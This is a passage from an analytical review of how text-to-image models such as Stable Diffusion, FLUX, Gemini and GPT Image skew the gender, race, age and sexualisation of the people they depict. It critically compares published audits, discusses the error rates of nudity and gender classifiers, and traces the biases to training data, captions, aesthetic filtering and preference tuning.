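Adding an emotion word to the prompt changed the demographics of the faces as well as their expressions. Across the eight models, men made up 58% of faces when the prompt had no emotion word, 95% with "angry", 91% with "disgusted" and 73% to 80% with "fearful", "sad" and "surprised". All five words also raised the share of white faces, from 49% to between 63% and 84%. "Angry" raised the share of people aged 40 to 59 from 8% to 54%. "Happy" left the gender balance unchanged and raised the share of Black faces from 8% to 19%. The results for "fearful" are less certain because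 some models often drew people covering their faces. The researchers had to replace 29% of the fearful images from Wan2.1 and 21% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) gives some support for the shift towards men. In that study, people labelled images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a FLUX.1 model. In the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, the share of men was 51% for positive emotions and 72% for negative ones. But the share of white people fell from 60% to 45%, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found, so the effect of negative emotions on race may depend on the model.

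### Whether Western and Chinese models differ

Four of the eight models come from Western developers (FLUX.1-schnell, Proteus, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA) and four from Chinese developers. Wei and colleagues conclude that the two groups have broadly similar biases, mainly because the groups' average distributions are close. For gender, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two averages is 0.006, while the mean divergence between pairs of Western models is 0.30.

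That comparison is uneven, because averaging four models first lets opposite skews cancel out. The Western average is 38% women and the Chinese average is 47%, but the Western figure includes both Proteus at 3% and SANA at 95%. Without SANA, the Western average would fall to 19%, so how close the two averages are depends on which models the researchers chose.

Comparing the models in pairs avoids this problem. The share of women differs by an average of 37 points between a Western and a Chinese model, 49 between two Western models and 35 between two Chinese models. A developer's region is therefore a poor predictor of a model's gender default, as Wei and colleagues argue. But a user who switches from a Western model to a Chinese one should expect a large change.

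The averages for race are misleading in the same way. Young Asian women are the most common group in the average for the Chinese models, at 23% of faces, but most of them come from Hunyuan-DiT. The other Chinese models showed a far smaller share of Asian people than China's population has. However, all eight models overrepresented young adults.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether one group was further from the world population than the other and found no significant difference. With four models per group, the test could reach significance only if the split by region produced the largest difference of any possible split. On gender, the Chinese models were on average 16 points closer to the world population, which could be a real difference that the test was too weak to confirm.

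### Prompts in Chinese

When Wei and colleagues translated the neutral prompt into Chinese, the share of women in Kolors's images fell from 46.2% to 0.3%, even though the Chinese wording was also gender-neutral. The gender balance of the other three Chinese models barely changed, so the drop isn't a general effect of prompting in Chinese.

Wei and colleagues suggest that Kolors may have learned from Chinese captions that paired neutral words for a person mostly with pictures of men, or that its developers may have balanced gender only for English prompts. The study used a single translation, so the effect may instead be specific to that phrase. Testing several Chinese phrases for "a person" would show whether the effect comes from the language or the wording.

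*Beyond Content* (2025) found a smaller difference in the same direction. Its gender-neutral prompts produced men in 32.2% of images when written in Chinese and 22.8% when written in English. The researchers suggest that work on reducing bias has concentrated on English, but note that their data can't establish this.

When prompted in Chinese, all four models still overrepresented white faces, and their racial shares were not close to those of China's population. This is evidence against the idea that English wording alone causes the excess.

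### Gemini and GPT Image

Balestri tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 as available on 28 January 2026. He used four wordings, each followed by "photorealistic", and generated 400 images per wording with each model, 3,200 in total. The table shows the share of women.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
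| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Gemini showed more women on every prompt, but its lead ranged from 27 percentage points for "someone" to 86 for "a human being". GPT Image's overall figure is a poor guide to its results for any one wording, and would have been 15% if Balestri had left out "someone". The four wordings fall in the same order for both systems, with "a human being" producing the fewest women and "someone" the most. An audit that used only one of these prompts could report that GPT Image favours men or women, depending on the prompt.

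The labels came from DeepFace, which has often mislabelled women as men in other tests. This error probably doesn't explain the contrast here, because DeepFace can recognise women in at least one system's images. It labelled 99% or more of Gemini's images as women on two of the prompts. Hand-labelling a sample of GPT's images would show whether DeepFace recognises women in those too.

In 1,600 images from each system, DeepFace classified 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's images and classified the remaining faces as Latino or Middle Eastern. In GPT's images, it found 38 Black and 6 Asian people.

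The systems differed in apparent age as well. The average was 26.5 years for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

These defaults may not carry over to newer versions or more detailed prompts. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven models on emergency scenes and found that both the person in crisis and the nearest bystander were usually men. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored 9.3 and GPT Image 1.5 scored 28.3 on a measure of distance from equal gender shares. Gemini 2.5's near-total female default therefore seems not to extend to its successor's emergency scenes, though the new model or the new prompts could explain the difference.

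Dai and colleagues report stereotype scores for two newer versions, 3.49 out of 5 for GPT Image 2 and 3.16 for Nano Banana 2, but these scores don't show whether either model still has the same gender default.

### Whether FLUX shows more men or more women

FLUX.1-schnell leans male in Wei and colleagues' audit, while FLUX.1-dev leans female in the hospital study. Two further studies add to the apparent conflict:

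| Study | FLUX version | Prompts | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | FLUX.1-schnell | A person | 64% |
| Vandewiele and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | Five hospital jobs | 24% |
| Porikli and Porikli | "Flux-1" | High-income roles, such as doctor and CEO | 98% |
| Porikli and Porikli | "Flux-1" | Low-income roles, such as janitor and waiter | 80% |
| Porikli and Porikli | "Flux-1" | Positive emotions | 35% |
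| *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description* | "FLUX" | Science and technology jobs, in English | 74% |

The last row comes from *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), which counted 108 men and 38 women.

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain these differences. Vandewiele et al. and Porikli and Porikli both labelled their images by hand and got opposite results for jobs. FairFace, which Wei et al. used, is accurate enough on gender that it could not have labelled 64% of the people as men if a large majority were women.

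The difference between schnell and dev may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because results for jobs from FLUX.1-dev alone range from mostly women to mostly men. Porikli and Porikli don't name their variant, so their results can't be attributed to either one.

Differences in the prompts probably account for much of the conflict. In Porikli and Porikli's study, FLUX produced 98% men for prompts about high-income roles but 35% for prompts about positive emotions. The emotion figures are all multiples of 5%, which suggests samples of about 20 images, but a difference this large is still unlikely to be chance.

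Image size may matter too, since Porikli and Porikli generated images at 512 × 512 pixels, half the width and height used in the hospital study.

The results are compatible because they concern different variants, prompts and settings. To separate the effect of the variant from that of the prompt, an auditor could run schnell and dev at 1024 × 1024 pixels on both Wei and colleagues' "person" prompt and the surgeon prompt. If dev showed mostly women on both prompts and schnell mostly men, the variant would be the main cause of the difference. If both variants showed mostly men for "a person" and mostly women for surgeons, the prompt would be.

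### Why darker skin need not mean less bias

Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, show why finding more dark-skinned people in a newer model's images does not necessarily mean progress. They used three versions of Stable Diffusion, generating 50 images with each version for each of 93 stigmatised identities, such as having psoriasis, being homeless or being Muslim, and for a person with no identity specified.

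They measured skin lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and counted 60 or below as dark. They measured variety as the average visible colour difference between each image's skin tone and the average skin tone for its prompt. People have trouble seeing colour differences of 5 or less.

| Measure | 1.5 | 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness, unspecified person | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
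| Lightness, average for stigmatised identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| Lightness, working class or poor person | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |
| Variety, unspecified person | 8.0 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Variety, average for stigmatised identities | 8.2 | 8.4 | 4.6 |

On prompts for an unspecified person, XL's average skin tone is darker than version 1.5's, but its images vary much less. A model can move its average by drawing nearly everyone with a similar medium tone, without showing a wider range of people.

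The darker faces can also be concentrated in particular prompts. A working class or poor person's skin was about 6 points darker than an unspecified person's in version 1.5, and 20 points darker in XL. This reflects a stronger link between dark skin and poverty, but pooling the images from all the prompts would make it look like better representation of dark-skinned people. XL also depicted race more narrowly. Between 2.1 and XL, the average lightness for Black or African American people fell from 45.9 to 32.7, although real skin tones in that group vary widely.

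Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that newer versions increasingly associate stigma in general with darker skin. The averages provide little support for this, because skin became about 9 points darker between 1.5 and XL both for stigmatised identities and for an unspecified person. In XL, people with disabilities had slightly lighter skin than the unspecified person. The evidence is stronger for poverty and some racial groups, though the poverty result comes from one prompt with 50 images per model.

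Lighting may explain some of the overall darkening. The prompts asked for daylight and a neutral background, but the researchers didn't correct the colours of the images. Lighting is a less convincing explanation for the 20-point gap within XL, unless the model also uses darker lighting when it depicts poor people.

In Balestri's results for "a person", Gemini's skin tones were darker than GPT's on average but varied less than half as much on the Monk scale (standard deviations of 0.61 and 1.48). On the PERLA scale, however, Gemini's tones varied slightly more than GPT's. A comparison of skin tone should therefore include the full distribution for each prompt, because the average doesn't show how much skin tone varies or which prompts produce the darker faces.

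## Comparing how far models sexualise the people they depict

Two models can show the same share of women but differ greatly in how those women are dressed and posed. Whether a depiction counts as sexualised depends on the prompt, so a nude figure counts if the prompt was "a woman" but not if it was "a nude woman".

Comparisons use two measures that are easy to confuse. The level is how often a model sexualises the people in one group, and the gap is the difference between two groups' levels:

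level = sexualised images of a group / all images of that group

gap = level for group A − level for group B

Some studies average a score over the images instead of counting them, but the distinction is the same.

The gap between women and men can shrink because a model sexualises both less often. If a model sexualises 20% of women and 5% of men, and its successor sexualises 10% and 2.5%, the gap halves from 15 points to 7.5, but women are still four times as likely as men to be sexualised. Publishing the rate for each group lets readers see both the lower rates and the smaller gap.

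The prompt should name the groups being compared. If it leaves gender open, a model that shows more women may get a higher overall sexualisation score even if it sexualises women no more than other models do. Sorting the images by gender afterwards can also distort the comparison. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepFace on images of women from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DeepFace classified 76.5% of them as women when the prompt gave only race and gender, but only 9.7% when the prompt added "unhappy", which tended to produce older women without make-up. An auditor who relied on DeepFace would count many of the less glamorous women as men, and could exaggerate the gap between women and men.

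### How nudity classifiers score an image

Most studies score images with a classifier for "not safe for work" (NSFW) content. A popular free one, by Gant Laborde, gives each image a probability for each of five categories: porn, "sexy" (sexually explicit but not pornographic), hentai (sexual cartoons), drawings and neutral. Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker instead compares the image's CLIP embedding with those of 17 undisclosed concepts, and returns a black picture if any match is too close.

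Scores from different classifiers aren't interchangeable. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) ran three similarly designed classifiers on the same censored contemporary artworks and got significantly different results. "Unsafe" can also cover much more than sexual content. *UnsafeBench* (2024), for example, tests classifiers on 11 categories of unsafe content.

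A bigger problem for measuring the gap is that classifiers may rate pictures of women as more sexual than comparable pictures of men. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran three classifiers on about 22,700 real photographs that they treated as safe for work. The table shows the percentage of these photographs that each classifier wrongly flagged.

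| Classifier | Women, web photos | Men, web photos | Women, MSCOCO photos | Men, MSCOCO photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-category network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-based classifier supplied with LAION-5B | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

MSCOCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. All three classifiers made more errors on women, but the difference varied widely between classifiers and was very small for the Safety Checker.

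The photographs weren't matched, so the women in the web photos may have worn more revealing clothes, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. When Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of each image drove the errors, all three classifiers often focused on women's faces. In one picture, the CLIP-based classifier focused on a woman's face although a man beside her was showing much more skin.

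The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) used commercial tools to compare more closely matched photographs, but far fewer of them. Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear 96% for "raciness" and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. One of the journalists, a man, then scored under 22% when he posed bare-chested and 97% when he put on a bra. The person was the same in both pictures, so the tool was reacting to a garment it associated with women. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer replied that initial results didn't suggest a disproportionate error rate for women.

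Like errors in gender labels, these errors can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model sexualises 5% of women and 5% of men, and a classifier catches 90% of those images. With the CLIP-based classifier's error rates on web photos, the flagged shares would be 22% for women and 5% for men. With the Safety Checker's error rates, they would be 10% for women and 8% for men.

Comparing images of women from one model with images of women from another is safer if the classifier's error rates are the same for both. In this example, a true difference of 10 points would then appear as about 7 points with the CLIP-based classifier.

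### Nationality and "sexy" scores in Stable Diffusion 2.1

The best-known measurements of sexualisation by nationality come from tests of Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) used the model to generate 50 images for each of 136 prompts. The prompts asked for "a front-facing photo" of a person, a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender, and some also named a continent or country. Ghosh and Caliskan hadn't planned to study sexualisation, but they noticed that the model's filter had replaced some images with black squares, and then scored all the images with Laborde's classifier.

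The average "sexy" score was 0.04 for men, 0.10 for nonbinary people and 0.26 for women. Women's scores depended strongly on the place named in the prompt. The average was 0.63 for Latin American women, while for British women it was 0.11 in the paper's text and 0.16 in its results table.

| Woman from | "Sexy" score | "Neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
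| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that the model sexualises non-Western women. The evidence is strong for Latin American women, but Ethiopian and Japanese women scored about as low as British women, and American women scored slightly higher than Egyptian women. With 50 images per prompt, chance can shift an average by up to about 0.14, so the order in the middle of the table means little.

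The exact values are doubtful as well. A classifier of this type normally gives each image five probabilities that add up to 1, so the averages for two categories can't total more than 1, but for Colombian women they total 1.24. The averages may come from different sets of images, or the calculation may contain an error.

Classifier bias could explain part of the gap between women and men. Ghosh and Caliskan respond by citing earlier work in which the classifier missed images that people considered unsafe. That suggests the scores are too low overall, but it doesn't show that the errors are equal for women and men.

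The differences among women are harder to dismiss as classifier error. All three classifiers that Leu and colleagues audited wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. If Laborde's classifier has the same tendency, it would be more likely to raise the British score than the Latin American one. The researchers also looked at the images themselves and found that American and European women appeared mostly in headshots, while the pictures of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women showed more of the body and emphasised it.

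The filter removed 17 of the 150 images of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. If the averages leave those images out, the true scores are probably a little higher, but giving each missing image the maximum score would raise the three countries' combined average only from 0.71 to 0.74.

### Changes between Stable Diffusion versions

Later versions produce fewer unsafe images when users try to get them. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce such images, many of them from the forum 4chan and the prompt-sharing site Lexica. They generated ten images per prompt with each of three versions and calculated the share that the Safety Checker flagged.

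| Version | Average share flagged |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 11.3% |

The fall from 1.5 to XL is nearly half. Two of the researchers also checked images from prompts where the newer versions had scored better, and saw exposed bodies gradually disappear. Version 2.1 responded less to openly sexual words but still produced nudity for some prompts that named an artist's style.

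These figures measure how easily a user can provoke a model, which may differ from how it responds to a request for an ordinary portrait. Most of the prompts were sexual, but others covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. Wu and colleagues also don't separate women from men, so the overall share could fall while the gap between them stayed the same, or partly because a newer version drew fewer women.

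Doh and colleagues generated 13,200 images each with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Asian woman". Each combination of race, gender and description had 200 images per version. Laborde's NSFW classifier flagged images of women more often than images of men in both versions. When Doh and colleagues inspected the images, they also found that women's necks, shoulders and chests were exposed more often than men's. They acknowledge that the classifier may be biased against women, so the results are better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is.

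The level and the gap can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model family. The two studies are consistent, since newer versions may comply less often with sexual prompts and still show more of women's bodies on ordinary ones.

A model can make women more glamorous without sexualising them, and a nudity classifier may not register the change. In 3.5 Medium, as measured by CLIP, women from prompts with no adjective looked more like women from "attractive" prompts than women from "unattractive" ones, but the same was not true of men. In 2.1, the faces of both women and men from prompts with no adjective had been closer to the "unattractive" ones.

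### What people saw in two newer models

Human raters can judge clothing and pose together and avoid the classifiers' known errors, but they bring their own views of what is sexual. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), 60 women and non-binary people in the UK, all regular social media users, rated 1,200 images. Half came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and half from F-Lite, which the company Freepik trained only on images marked as safe for work. The prompts asked for a full-length photo of a man, woman or non-binary person and described features such as the nose, lips or hair.

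Three people rated each image from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). Of their ratings, 56% were 1 and 22% were 4 or higher. The paper describes the 22% as the share of images with explicit content, but it is a share of ratings, and a 4 may mean only that the rater found the image mildly sexual.

The raters' answers didn't differ significantly between the two models. That is surprising for F-Lite, given how Freepik chose its training images, but it doesn't prove that the models are equal. Raters disagreed fairly often, which makes small differences harder to detect. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.57 on this question and 0.77 on skin tone.

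The 22% also can't be compared with the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, because a full-length photo shows more of the body than a front-facing portrait and so leaves more room for a sexualised image. An audit could test this by prompting each model for both.

### Community checkpoints

Many people who use Stable Diffusion run a downloaded checkpoint instead of the version Stability AI released. The checkpoint is a complete set of weights, usually made by another user who trained the original model further. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, studied CivitAI, a large website for sharing such models. They gave the single-word prompts "woman" and "man" to the ten checkpoints with the most downloads in January 2025, and to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, from which most of the ten derive.

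The popular checkpoints mostly showed women nude and often showed men in professional clothes. The two original models showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

The contrast is striking, but the test was very small. The researchers used one seed and judged the images by eye, without scores. One picture is weak evidence of a checkpoint's default, and the ten pictures aren't fully independent, because related models can produce similar pictures from the same seed. The result makes it likely that popular checkpoints sexualise women more than their base models do, but it can't show by how much or rank the checkpoints.

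A larger version would need relatively few images. About 200 per group are enough to distinguish a share of 10% from one of 20%, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two shares. Testing all 12 models on both words would then take 4,800 images.

Wagner and Cetinic also analysed a sample of about 40,600 images that users had posted to CivitAI. Women outnumbered men by about six to one. The site rated 85% of the images of women and 74% of those of men as not suitable for all ages. These figures partly reflect what users asked for and chose to post, so they don't measure any model's default behaviour. The site's ratings also rely partly on automatic classifiers, which could account for some of the 11-point gap.

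The tags creators give their models show the same interest more directly. Of all models and add-ons tagged "woman", 21% were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those tagged "man".

Models can frame nude men and nude women differently. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion models, including the popular checkpoints Epic Realism and Dream Shaper. In its results, 54% of the images of nude men stopped at the waist, while only 18% of the images of nude women covered or left out the genitals. A classifier that detects genitals would therefore flag more images of women even if the model produced as many nude men as nude women.

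### Race, apparent age and clothing

Models can also sexualise one racial group more than another. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova compared Meta's hosted image generator with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Playground v2.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Their 192 raters estimated each subject's age and scored how revealing the clothing was, from 1 to 5. The results below come only from prompts that gave an adult age. A positive number means that raters judged Black subjects to be older, or to be wearing more revealing clothing, than white subjects of the same stated age.

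| Model | Difference in judged age | Difference in clothing score |
|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 3.5 years* | 0.77* |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.5 years* | 0.12 |
| Meta's generator | 2.2 years* | 0.21 |
| FLUX.1-dev | −0.5 years | 0.07 |

Asterisks mark differences that are significant at the 1% level after correction for multiple tests. The other differences are not significant even at the 10% level.

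Playground has the clearest racial gap on both questions. The clothing score is more direct evidence of sexualisation, since looking older isn't sexual in itself.

Castleman and Korolova report bias in Playground and Meta's generator, and write that Stable Diffusion and FLUX don't show similar bias. For adults, that description fits FLUX but only partly fits Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's clothing gap is small and could be chance, but its age gap of 2.5 years is significant and slightly larger than that of Meta's generator. Stable Diffusion and Meta's generator look similar on both measures.

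Each model produced only 60 images per racial group, so this comparison could have missed a modest difference in clothing. The prompts also described the subjects' looks in flattering terms, and plainer prompts might give different results.

### Why a small gap can hide a high level

In the adult condition, FLUX has the smallest clothing gap in the table, but raters scored the clothing in its images as significantly more revealing than the clothing in images from Playground or Meta's generator. FLUX's scores were similar for Black and white subjects and higher for both, so the small gap doesn't mean that FLUX sexualises people least.

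A model whose clothing scores average 4.0 for both white and Black subjects, where higher means more revealing, has a gap of zero. One that averages 2.0 for white subjects and 2.7 for Black subjects has a gap of 0.7. Ranking the two by gap alone puts the first ahead, although it shows everyone in more revealing clothes. A developer could also close the second model's gap by raising the score for white subjects to 2.7.

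Which measure matters more depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing a generator for staff portraits would want a low level of sexualisation for everyone. Someone asking whether a model demeans one group needs to know the gap between groups, and would have good reason to object to Playground's gap even though its overall level is lower than FLUX's.

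## Training choices that make models differ

The maker of a text-to-image model collects captioned images, selects some of them, chooses a text encoder and trains the denoising network. Many makers then tune the model on people's preferences or turn it into a faster version, and users may train it further. Each step could change who appears in the generated images, but outsiders can check only some of these steps.

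### What the makers disclose

Early versions of Stable Diffusion are the easiest to check because Stability AI trained them on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.86 billion links to web images with their captions. Researchers can look up the images whose captions mention an engineer and count the women.

Developers have disclosed much less about the training data of later models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) quotes Stability AI as saying that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was trained on a "wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available ...", which could describe almost any collection. Black Forest Labs and Playground have released weights but not their training images.

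Information on preference tuning is also incomplete. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, read the technical reports and blog posts for 18 open-weight models on a public leaderboard. Ten models had some preference tuning and three had none. The documents didn't show whether the other five, which include FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-dev, had any. Playground v2.5 wasn't among the 18, but its technical report describes tuning on human preferences.

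| Model | Training images | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | Parts of LAION-5B | None reported |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | General description only | No |
| FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-dev | Not released | Unclear |
| Playground v2.5 | Not released | Yes |
| Qwen-Image | Not released | Yes |

### The images and their captions

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* gives the most detailed count of who appears in this kind of data. Its software found and labelled about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women. About 28% were labelled as white, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half had no clear racial label, so white people were the majority of those with one.

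The gender imbalance in the collection is much smaller than in many models' output. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed 77% men across the 20 occupations in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. A model learns to match pictures to captions, so the overall count matters less than which people appear with which words. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the collection overall, and the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times as high. The study didn't test whether prompts with those words produce the same pattern.

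A model could also exaggerate the patterns in its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with 62 occupations. For each one they took 500 random training images whose captions mentioned it. They then generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic", and used CLIP to label gender in both sets. Their measure was

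amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

For version 1.4, this averaged 12.57 points, so the output looked far more skewed than the data.

Much of that gap came from the captions. On average, 59.5% of them stated the person's gender, which the prompts never did, and they tended to state it when it was unexpected. For example, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. If women appeared in 20% of all training images of mechanics, they would appear in only about 10% of those whose captions don't state a gender. The prompt "a mechanic" resembles those captions, so a model that shows 10% women would be copying the relevant part of its data fairly accurately.

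Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts:

| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 points |
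| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

Similar captions help because words have several meanings. Random captions with "president" often referred to the head of a company or club, whereas the prompt produced national leaders. The last row is partly an easy test, since many captions specified a gender. For captions that didn't, amplification was still only 2.05 points.

Some of the gap remains unexplained. With similar, gender-free captions, amplification was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" but 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of". The average may also miss large changes, because the study excluded occupations where the majority gender differed between the training images and the output. For example, it would have excluded an occupation that went from 55% women in the training images to 10% in the output.

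Two makers could train on the same pictures and still get models with different defaults if their captions differ. If one maker rewrote every caption to state the person's gender, the prompt "a mechanic" would no longer match a set of captions attached mostly to pictures of men. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts, but they didn't test this.

### How well word counts predict the output

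*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* asks a related question across far more words. For each of more than 2,000 descriptions of people, such as "sailor" or "client", the researchers found the images whose captions contained the word and which showed only women or only men. They calculated the share showing women. They then generated up to 500 images per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, aiming for 100 with one clearly gendered person, and fitted a straight line:

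predicted % women in output = a + b × % women in training images

The line accounted for 64% of the variation between words (R²) in version 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4, so how often a word appears with pictures of women is a good guide to whether the model will draw a woman for it. Allowing the line to curve added only one to three percentage points.

The paper's summary, that this predicts 60–70% of gender bias, is easy to misread because R² describes differences between words and leaves out the overall level. If a model's share of women were exactly 20 percentage points lower than in the training images for every word, the line would still fit perfectly, because the constant a would account for the difference. The result therefore can't show whether a model exaggerates the bias in its training data, which Seshadri and colleagues set out to measure.

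The word counts also come from LAION-400M, but Stability AI trained these models on parts of LAION-5B. The two collections are probably similar, though the mismatch may have weakened the fit. Nobody retrained a model on data with different word counts, so this is a correlation, although it has a plausible mechanism.

The researchers couldn't draw a conclusion about race because too few words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. As a result, there is evidence linking gender skews to training data, but no similar evidence for the white majorities in so many comparisons.

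### Selecting images for beauty

Developers often train only on the better-looking images they collect. LAION's founder built a program that predicts how people would rate their liking for an image from 1 to 10, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with its scores.

Taylor and colleagues found that this selection favours pictures of women. They compared captions from the 1.2 billion images in the selected dataset, which all score at least 4.5, with captions from the images that score 6.5 or more. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to reach the higher score, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The scoring program was trained on ratings from a narrow group of people. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Most of the rest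 were AI-generated pictures, for which 50 volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings.

The effect on a finished model could still be small. Only about one image in 1,900 scores 6.5 or higher, and 2.5% of the captions in that group contain "woman" or "women". Training a model on everything above 4.5 would apply the same filter less strictly.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on the selected images for longer than 1.4 did, so comparing the two gives a rough check. In the first comparison by Seshadri and colleagues, amplification barely changed, from 12.57 points in 1.4 to 12.07 in 1.5. But that measure doesn't distinguish shifts towards women from shifts towards men, so a shift towards women in every occupation could lower amplification in mostly male jobs, raise it in mostly female ones, and leave the average almost unchanged.

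### The text encoder

A text encoder can bring in associations from data that the image model's maker never saw. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use OpenAI's CLIP text encoder, whose training data are private, so Seshadri and colleagues couldn't work out how much the encoder contributed to their results.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* tested public versions of CLIP trained on that dataset. For each word, it measured whether CLIP's numbers for the word were closer to its numbers for pictures of women or of men. The word counts accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in this measure, depending on the test pictures. An encoder can therefore learn much the same gender associations as an image model, but the result doesn't show how much those associations change the finished pictures.

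Stability AI changed the encoder between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but it also changed the training images, partly by filtering out more sexual content, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that the share of men barely changed, while Wilson and colleagues found darker skin in 2.1's images of an unspecified person. Isolating the encoder's effect would require training two networks on the same images with different encoders, which few outside researchers could afford.

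### Tuning on human preferences

In preference tuning, people compare several images and choose the ones they like best. A second network, called a preference model or reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores new images. The developer then adjusts the image model so its images score higher. Widely used preference models include PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series.

People's choices partly reflect who is in the picture. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. This tendency appeared when they ranked by image quality and was stronger when they ranked by aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after the ranking, so their rankings may have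 influenced their ratings.

Preference models also seem to learn a bias toward attractive faces. The researchers used software to alter 40 facial traits one at a time and recorded how the scores changed. In four of the five preference models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, ranging from 0.49 for MPS to 0.68 for HPSv2.1. The correlation was weaker, at 0.30, for ImageReward, whose raters had been told to put less emphasis on personal taste.

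When Mannering and colleagues tuned a small face generator with PickScore, its faces became younger and more often female, and many non-white faces became white. That generator draws only faces and takes no prompts, so it is a limited guide to FLUX or Qwen-Image. They also adjusted the starting noise of a text-to-image model, PixArt-α, to raise the HPSv2.1 score without changing the model's weights. Of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male.

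But preference tuning doesn't always make a model show more women. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned one video model separately with three preference models. Their prompts named an ethnic group and an activity but no gender, as in "An East Asian person is baking cookies". On their gender scale, 0 meant no skew and positive values meant more men.

| Version of the video model | Gender score |
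|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.80 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 0.91 |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 0.23 |
| Tuned with PickScore | 0.37 |

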